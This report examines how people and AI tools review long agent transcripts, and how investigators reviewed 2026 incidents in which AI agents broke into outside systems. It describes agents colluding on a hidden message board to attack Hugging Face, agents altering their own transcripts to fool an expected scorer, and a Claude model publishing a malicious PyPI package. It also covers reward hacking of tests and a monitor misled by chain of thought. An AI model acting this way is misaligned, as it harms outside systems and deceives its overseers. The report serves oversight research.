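*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. It reports that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. However, only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 people and has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% chose AI judges. Human checking was common among these respondents, but their answers don't show whether it was always the main method, how many runs people read or how they selected those runs.

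Many of these agents were easier to review than those in the annotation studies, since 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The data come from 2025, and agents that work for longer would need to be reviewed differently. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. The teams that used AI judges sent low-confidence outputs to experts and randomly sampled some of the high-confidence ones. Screening needs this random sampling to check the work it doesn't flag.

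How much people have to read also depends on how well an agent's confidence predicts its mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. One type of case asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and cases below a chosen level would go to a person. If the system keeps a share c of cases and gets a share a of them right, and people get a share h of the rest right, the overall reliability is

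R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

The researchers chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit on R was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the models to qualify, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. By the formula, it was right on about 84% of the cases people didn't review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

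The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Systems report confidence at discrete levels, so a threshold can overshoot the target, and both systems ended well above 76%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

No people reviewed the cases in this study. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time (h = 90%), although the cases a system is unsure about may also be harder for people. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time. An operator whose reviewers were right 75% of the time could therefore use Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4.

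A target of 76% is also very different from a limit of 1 in 10,000. The final test used 375 cases, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate was below about 0.8%.

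## Can software prepare the evidence for human checking?

Screening reduces the number of runs people must read, but a single run may still be too long for anyone to read in full. Several tools published in autumn 2026 list findings from a run and link each one to the part of the record that supports it, so a person can check the list instead of the whole transcript.

### From a long run to a few linked items

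SAURON, the system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, starts from criteria that people have written for a task. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. The record behind that reply contains 51 events, and the task has 30 criteria. One is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. SAURON checks it in five steps:

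1. A small AI model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. An investigator, also an AI model, searches the transcript and the final files. Each search returns a limited amount of text. The investigator finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim, together with the location of its source.
4. A separate verifier retrieves the source and checks the claim against it. If it can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.
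5. The investigator proposes a verdict, which the system accepts only if verified claims support it. The system then saves a receipt listing those claims and their locations.

A person who doubts the verdict has two numbers to compare and two places to look.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, needs no list of criteria. Ordinary code divides the transcript into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier, its original text and its location. The code groups these pieces into "behaviours", each made up of a demand, an action and a response, and then groups behaviours that share an objective. An AI model, the monitor, reads the result and lists the decisions that the user should confirm. For example, it might point out that the agent deletes saved data when closing a session, although the user wanted to keep that data.

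*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs new checks as well as reading old records. One AI model lists the claims in the agent's work. Another lists the task's requirements without seeing that work, so the agent can't reduce the goal to passing the supplied tests. Other models devise checks, run them in a reconstructed copy of the finished environment and review the results. Ordinary software combines the results into a verdict and saves the evidence as a certificate. Under the system's rules, a log entry alone can't settle whether the finished product meets a requirement.

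*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a tool that arranges an agent's whole run on a timeline. Some of its scanners copy recorded facts, such as when the operator sent a message or how many tokens each step used. Others ask an AI model to label each step with an activity from a list the evaluators define. A reviewer can follow any label back to its source in the transcript.

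### How accurate are the tools?

People had labelled 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant episodes as met or unmet. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts matched the human labels. Its verdicts differed from the labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of these cases it had used a stricter interpretation of the criterion. All but three of the differences were about what the criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed. The two annotators had disagreed with each other on about 5% of the criteria before a senior colleague settled the labels.

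The researchers also tested SAURON with parts switched off, on a smaller set of 860 criteria. Removing its access to the transcript lowered its F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, by 0.15, while removing the check on claims lowered it by only 0.03.

SAURON worked from criteria that people had written, so it did not have to choose which questions to ask. AgentMonBench, the benchmark that accompanies EBG, tests that harder skill. One of its three parts uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the record from before the objection and has to find the decision that led to it. With the plain transcript, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. All eight did better with EBG, but still only reached 37% to 61%.

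For the other two parts, the researchers either deleted requirements from a task description or changed what a program did in ways its existing tests didn't detect. EBG helped all eight models locate the relevant code, though it didn't always improve their understanding of it.

A monitor can also waste a reviewer's time by flagging decisions that don't matter. The researchers tested three of the models with EBG on 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not:

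| Monitor | Flagged when there was something to raise | Flagged when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so the user still has to do the sorting. GLM-5.3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the sessions that mattered.

Sun and colleagues tested their system on 445 recorded runs, five attempts at each of 89 programming tasks. The system had to pick a successful attempt for each task, but its choice mattered only in the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. It picked a success in 30 of them, compared with 24 when the same AI model simply scored the transcripts. That count of 30 may be too high, because a task counted even if a successful attempt only tied for first place.

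Transect's case study has no accuracy figure. It covers one run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper and delegated work to 79 sub-agents. The timeline showed a long opening spent on permissions and tools, and later repeated cycles of writing and reviewing the manuscript. About 22,000 tokens went to devising solutions and 10.7 million to writing and self-review. These figures depend on labels that an AI model assigned and that nobody had compared with human labels.

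None of these tests measured people's decisions. The SAURON and EBG experiments used human labels as an answer key, Sun and colleagues used a benchmark's automatic grades, and the Transect study is a demonstration. So they can't show whether a person with a receipt or a timeline decides better than one with the transcript. The closest evidence comes from an approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where linking a file to its source data may have reduced unsafe approvals, but the result was uncertain.

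### What a shortened record loses

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested whether AI verifiers reach the same verdict when part of the record is hidden. They used four sets of agent runs, seven models and four ways of prompting them. Each model judged the full record and then shortened versions of it. The table shows how many of the verdicts that were correct on the full record became wrong or disappeared:

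| What the verifier saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several small operations shown as one larger action | 31.0% |
| A delegated task shown only as a request and a result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history replaced with a marker | 20.3% |

Whether a model gives a wrong verdict or none matters to reviewers, who know to check the source when a verdict is missing but get no warning when it is wrong. When several operations appeared as one, models that judged the record directly changed 15.8% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones and gave no verdict in 0.7% of cases. Models that first had to cite evidence and decide whether it was sufficient changed 10.6% to wrong ones and gave no verdict in 24.0%. The comparison is rough because the two groups started with different sets of correct verdicts.

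Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller experiment with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli tried three remedies. Asking the models again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, so part of the loss was probably due to the models' inconsistency. Restoring only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A summary such as "edited file, ran tests" resembles the version with names only, so it also needs to include the commands, their arguments and their outputs.

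These results are for AI verifiers, and people may cope better or worse with a shortened record. The experiment also deleted earlier history instead of summarizing it, so a well-written summary might preserve more verdicts.

### Correct facts and wrong verdicts

Even a complete and accurate set of facts can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) asked small AI models to report what a software check had found and then give a verdict. In one condition, a model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to reach a conclusion.

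The reverse happened in another experiment. Gao requested 128 responses, and the models delivered 122 verdicts, all of them correct. But only 95 of the 128 responses also got the facts right and claimed no more than the evidence covered. A reviewer who checks only the verdict will miss these errors, and the same faulty reasoning may produce a wrong verdict on the next run.

One of Gao's cases shows how a true fact can mislead a person. Programs often hold output in memory, and "flushing" forces it out. In Django, a widely used web framework, the flush function on one output object did nothing. The test for the repair writes some text, calls flush, writes more text and then checks that a flush happened at some point. An agent left the flush function broken but made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed.

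A reviewer could confirm that the agent edited the file and that the test ran and passed, and still accept a failed repair. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes and then calling the flush function alone. The patch also crashed on outputs that accepted text but had no flush function, although these had worked before the patch. To notice either problem, a reviewer needs to see the test code and the patch side by side, because an item such as "flush test passed" is accurate but leaves out why the test passed.

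The EBG paper describes a similar case. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it had verified a connection to an outside service because all four checks had passed. With EBG attached, it found that the checks had reused a stored response and that nobody had contacted the service, and it corrected its report. In this and four other cases, Codex disclosed a problem only when EBG was attached. The researchers adapted the cases from known failures and ran each version once, so the results illustrate the method but don't establish a success rate.

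Better selection won't fix all such errors. When three monitors using EBG failed to identify the decision that a real user had objected to, they had the necessary evidence every time but misjudged it.

### What the reviewer never sees

Suppose a tool reduces the booking agent's run to twelve items, and the developer confirms that all twelve match their sources. If the agent had also edited the payment file and the tool had missed it, the developer would see the same twelve items. By the same-records lemma, those items alone can't support the claim that the agent changed only permitted files. A single forbidden edit among the items would contradict that claim, so software that selects evidence is much better suited to finding violations than to ruling them out.

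Reviewers are also likely to overestimate such a tool, because they can catch an invented item by following its link but can't tell from the page that an item is missing. A tool that invented nothing but missed half of all faults would appear to them to make no mistakes.

AgentMonBench gives an idea of how often omissions happen, because the researchers knew where the relevant code was. Across the two parts with deleted requirements and altered programs, three monitors failed on 7% to 15% of the items because they never received the code they needed. Sometimes the monitor had not opened the right file, and sometimes EBG had left out the relevant part. A person reading the same view would have missed that code too.

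In the Transect case study, only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence that an output contains no hypothesis, because each output gets one main label and a hypothesis may occur in passing. The activity labels also cover only the lead agent's outputs, while the sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens, so a hypothesis that a sub-agent proposed would not appear under that label.

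Current models may be weak at choosing what matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings. This evidence is indirect, because the work included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and reviewing transcripts may be easier or harder. But a tool that condenses a long run also has to choose what matters, and the reviewer depends on that choice.

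### Checking beyond the list

Links back to the source are the easiest safeguard to provide, and they work well against false items. They help less with omissions because a reviewer must first suspect that something is missing. In the study by Sheshanarayana and Goli, verifiers that could request the hidden records still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when several operations appeared as one. Reviewers can get more from a link by also reading what surrounds the linked passage. SAURON's investigator can retrieve an event with summaries of the three events before it and the three after it, and a person could do the same.

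For some claims, software can replace selected evidence with a complete list. SAURON treats "the agent never used this tool" as established only after checking every recorded tool call. A search that finds nothing doesn't count, because it may have used the wrong words or covered only part of the record. The booking developer could similarly ask for every recorded write outside the two folders. This works only if the log has a field that identifies such writes, and it removes the selection problem for that question only as far as the log is complete.

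Random audits of the discarded material can catch omissions that nobody thought to ask about, but they are weak protection for any one run. Suppose a tool divides a run into 2,000 passages and shows the reviewer 20, and one of the other 1,980 contains a forbidden edit. A reviewer who reads 50 of the discarded passages at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it. Auditing 1,000 runs with the same problem would reveal about 25 omissions, enough to show that the tool is unreliable. An operator should therefore use these audits to measure the tool, not to clear a particular run.

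Transect has a partial version of this safeguard. It can have an AI model recheck a random sample of its labels, along with labels that seem doubtful. Since every output in the case study had a label, this check could find a hypothesis mislabelled as debugging. But the checker is also a model and may make the same mistake.

Using different models for acting and reviewing reduces that risk. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model select the evidence about itself. In the Transect case study, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the work of an agent that used the same model. It gave 82% of the outputs the same research label in all five passes, but a model can make the same mistake every time. SAURON's main results come from a GPT-5.6 model reviewing a Claude agent. Its developers did not systematically test whether verifiers favour agents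 from their own model family.

A different model adds little if it reads the same shortened record, because it doesn't have the omitted material either. Two models are more useful if each selects evidence separately from the full transcript and their lists are then compared. Suppose one lists 20 important passages and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. If they choose independently, the second model has found half of the first model's passages, so its 15 are probably about half of all the important ones. That puts the total at about 30. The two lists cover 25 of these, so about five are missing from both. If the models tend to overlook the same passages, more than five are missing.

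Sun and colleagues also replaced the model in every role of their system with a stronger one and examined cases where the original had gone wrong. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth, but it ranked them incorrectly. The original verifier returned "verified" because the delivered document matched the agent's own ranking. The stronger model did not mark the result as verified. But both models accepted a faulty database repair after comparing it with the agent's own repaired copy. Both also rejected a correct program because it used a standard part of Python that the task hadn't listed.

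Re-execution gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on what a tool selected from the log. In one task, the agent had to write a fast function that takes a small matrix A and finds its largest eigenvalue λ and the matching vector v, so that Av = λv. The agent's solution received full marks on the benchmark, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the equation failed.

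The fault was a rounding error. For a matrix with top row (a, b), the function used the vector (b, λ − a). In the counterexample, a and λ were both about −5.4 × 10²³ and differed by less than 1. The computer can't represent such a small difference between such large numbers, so it calculated λ − a as zero, which gave the wrong vector. The benchmark had missed the error because its correctness tests tried only one matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the answers.

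Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. The agent's own stress test had reported a failure of this kind before the agent delivered the code, but that doesn't establish that the agent meant to exploit the benchmark. The fault is much easier to establish because anyone can run the function on that one matrix and see it fail, regardless of what else the certificate leaves out.

A successful re-run is less conclusive than a failed one because it covers only the inputs somebody tried. It also needs a reference that the agent didn't produce, as the document ranking and the database repair show. Some checks can't run at all, including the decisive ones in two of the six tasks where the system failed to pick a successful attempt. In one of those two tasks, the system would have needed an image-analysis model that its test environment couldn't run.

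Re-execution is also slow. Checking one run took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. Re-execution mainly tests what the agent left behind, so running the finished program again won't help a reviewer check a claim that the agent never opened a customer's file. For that, the reviewer needs a complete record of file access.

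## What happened when investigators reviewed real incidents?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on samples, AI readers, reruns and comparisons between records. In both cases, fuller records later changed their conclusions.

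### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a server that supplied them with software packages. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked.

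*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents collaborated and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training were out of scope. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

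### Tracing messages back to runs

The investigators had a set of transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. OpenAI controlled both records, but different systems had written them, so a message that no transcript accounted for would show that all or part of a run was missing from the transcripts.

The transcripts arrived in stages, and tracing showed how much the early sets had left out:

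| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Little with confidence, because the larger sets arrived late |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They found the writers of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They found the agents behind 99 of 100 sampled messages |

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the flaws the agents had used. After the second visit, it searched in more detail and found the writers of six of the 15 messages. It also traced a larger sample and estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule, supplying the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. Without the tracing, the investigators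 might have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

For the final estimate, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out file fragments. An AI agent searched every transcript for the exact action that had written each message, and tried again by other means if it failed. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had written the message but not the action, and it couldn't trace the last one.

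Some of the missing actions happened after the point where a transcript was cut off. Others happened during periods missing from the record because an agent's working environment had reset. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages that it had evidently posted but couldn't remember sending.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 successes in 100 starts at about 94.6%. For the second, the sample result was 93 in 100, which gives an interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on the length of the resets, was that 3% to 4% of activity was lost to resets, which is consistent with these results.

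These figures cover only activity on that board. OpenAI estimated that the board contained at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server, but the investigators did not check this estimate carefully. The agents also exchanged some files elsewhere.

Agents might have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the server. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out.

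### Reconstructing when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. Without these, the investigators couldn't tell who had discovered a technique and who had copied it. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time tₐ at step a and t_b at step b, the estimate for a step k between them is

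tₖ = tₐ + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t_b − tₐ).

An agent that saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60 would estimate 10:10 for step 50. The formula assumes that all steps take equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 estimates, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy.

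The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, an agent had seen the time, and the method was right to within seconds. For the other ten, the method estimated the time and was right to within a few minutes. This check is valuable because the exact times came from a different record, but it is small. By the zero-failure formula, up to a quarter of all estimates could be badly wrong even if ten chosen at random were good. The investigators warn that some estimates may be off by hours.

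One agent appeared to have altered its transcript before the message board existed, which would have made this the earliest known case. The investigators now think the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had altered nothing.

### A thousand pages of machine analysis

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would have taken one person about 36 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

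The investigators ran twelve searches of the whole dataset, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The model read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to make much use of the final results of three of the searches.

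The investigators tried to check the analysis agents' work by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators expect other errors remain. They also included anecdotes that AI agents had found and summarized, without reading the transcripts deeply enough to confirm what had happened.

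The AI readers could also be too sympathetic. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the first reader had made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

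GPT-5.6 Sol was not an independent reader either. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and most of the others ran on an internal research model from the same company. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this would earn a low grade for the independence of the auditor's tools. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

Investigators also found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, but OpenAI's setup had no such scorer. An early search for deception missed all of these alterations. The later search that counted them also missed several that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher. Larger or subtler alterations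 would have been harder to find.

These problems most weaken the claims that something rarely happened. The searches found few signs that agents were trying to hide from people, only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. AI readers that overlooked altered passages may have overlooked such cases too. The message counts and the tracing are much less affected, because the counts came mainly from matching text patterns and the tracing had a measured success rate.

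Wijk and colleagues believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. They also say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without AI.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure what the original meant. Readers of the public report can't check those paraphrases against the original passages.

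The investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some links in the evidence chain depend on OpenAI's own statements, including its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

The investigators also disclose that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say they stand by their conclusions regardless.

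### The scan that missed a batch

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Each occurred during a security exercise that an outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed a batch containing the fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer.

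The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At 30 minutes each, people would have needed 4.6 million hours to read them, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

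The scan found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of its sensitivity. Even if the four had been a random sample of such incidents, this result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. They were also easier to find than unknown cases, because Anthropic designed the scan after studying them. The company does not report having people read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. That stage looked for internet access, so it could miss serious misconduct that showed no sign of such access.

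### Why Anthropic changed its account of what Claude believed

On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It based this on Claude's chain of thought, in which Claude regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later concluded that the models' words could not support such a strong claim about what they believed.

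In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognize that it was on the real internet. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it usually didn't during the task.

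Anthropic then used resampling, in which its researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue many times. An AI grader recorded what the model did. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against this should have made it attack less often.

Signs of a real system mostly didn't change what the model did. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, these signs raised the share of continuations that called the target possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the continuations.

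Resampling changed the interpretation of the other two incidents as well:

| Model | What the original run suggested | What resampling added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It attacked because it thought the internet was simulated | Evidence of a real system changed what it wrote much more than what it did |
| Internal research model | It stopped when it recognized a real company | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point |
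| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the target was real and attacked anyway | Its behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission |

The case of the internal research model shows how misleading one transcript can be. A careful reader would have seen a model that stopped once it understood the situation, and every link in that account would have been accurate. But the reruns suggest that the model stopped when it did by luck, and it never stopped in the reruns where the company's name was fictitious.

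Resampling let investigators distinguish between two explanations for Opus 4.7's behavior that they could not tell apart from the transcript. The model acted against the real company's website in about 69% of unmodified reruns. The rate was 67% when they added a registration record for a business several years old, but fell to 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted. Most of the remaining actions only read data. A more forceful note from the user reduced the rate to zero.

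The researchers also tested how long an instruction remained effective. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder was three turns old. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's own recent activity affected how it interpreted new evidence.

The method has limits. In the longer reruns, another AI model simulated the systems' replies, and each rerun began with a history of what the agent had already done. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and couldn't check all their verdicts by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other.

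Asking the model was less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Tools that examine the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not express.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". These are interpretations, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. They found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

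Anthropic also gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's insistence that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. Human reviewers may be just as easy to persuade, so they should look at an agent's actions before reading its reasons.

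Even the revised review contained factual errors. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected it to state that PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and that the research model had gained access to only one neighbouring system, not several.

### How much access do investigators need?

Anthropic could run these experiments because it had the models, but Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written about their motives but couldn't change the evidence to see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

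On 28 July, two days before the investigators' first full day at OpenAI, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour.

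Anthropic's agreement with METR about the four Claude incidents comes closer to this. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI.

In October, METR set out terms for assessing AI companies more generally. A company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned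 conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of these terms, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

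Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier, stricter agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential evidence to disclose. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

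When a link in an evidence chain is redacted, a checker can see that someone signed off on it but can't see the source. METR's table at least identifies what is missing, as the rule for undecidable claims requires. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had objected to this kind of reliance shortly before METR published its terms. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An expert's verdict might be enough in a field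 with settled methods, but without them other researchers need the evidence to judge whether the expert's method was any good.

Others doubt that access is the main problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that access leads to useful results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatable tests would also ease the conflict over redaction, because other researchers with access to the model could run them without seeing the confidential evidence.

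The harshest criticism concerns METR's position rather than the redactions. In September, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, whom its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In response, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

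Money can solve part of this problem. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should let it hire more people. It doesn't take payment from companies for assessing them, so in that respect it is more independent than an auditor the company pays. But on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the top grade for control also requires enforceable access. METR's access depends on agreements with the companies, and a company that dislikes a finding can decline to sign the next agreement.
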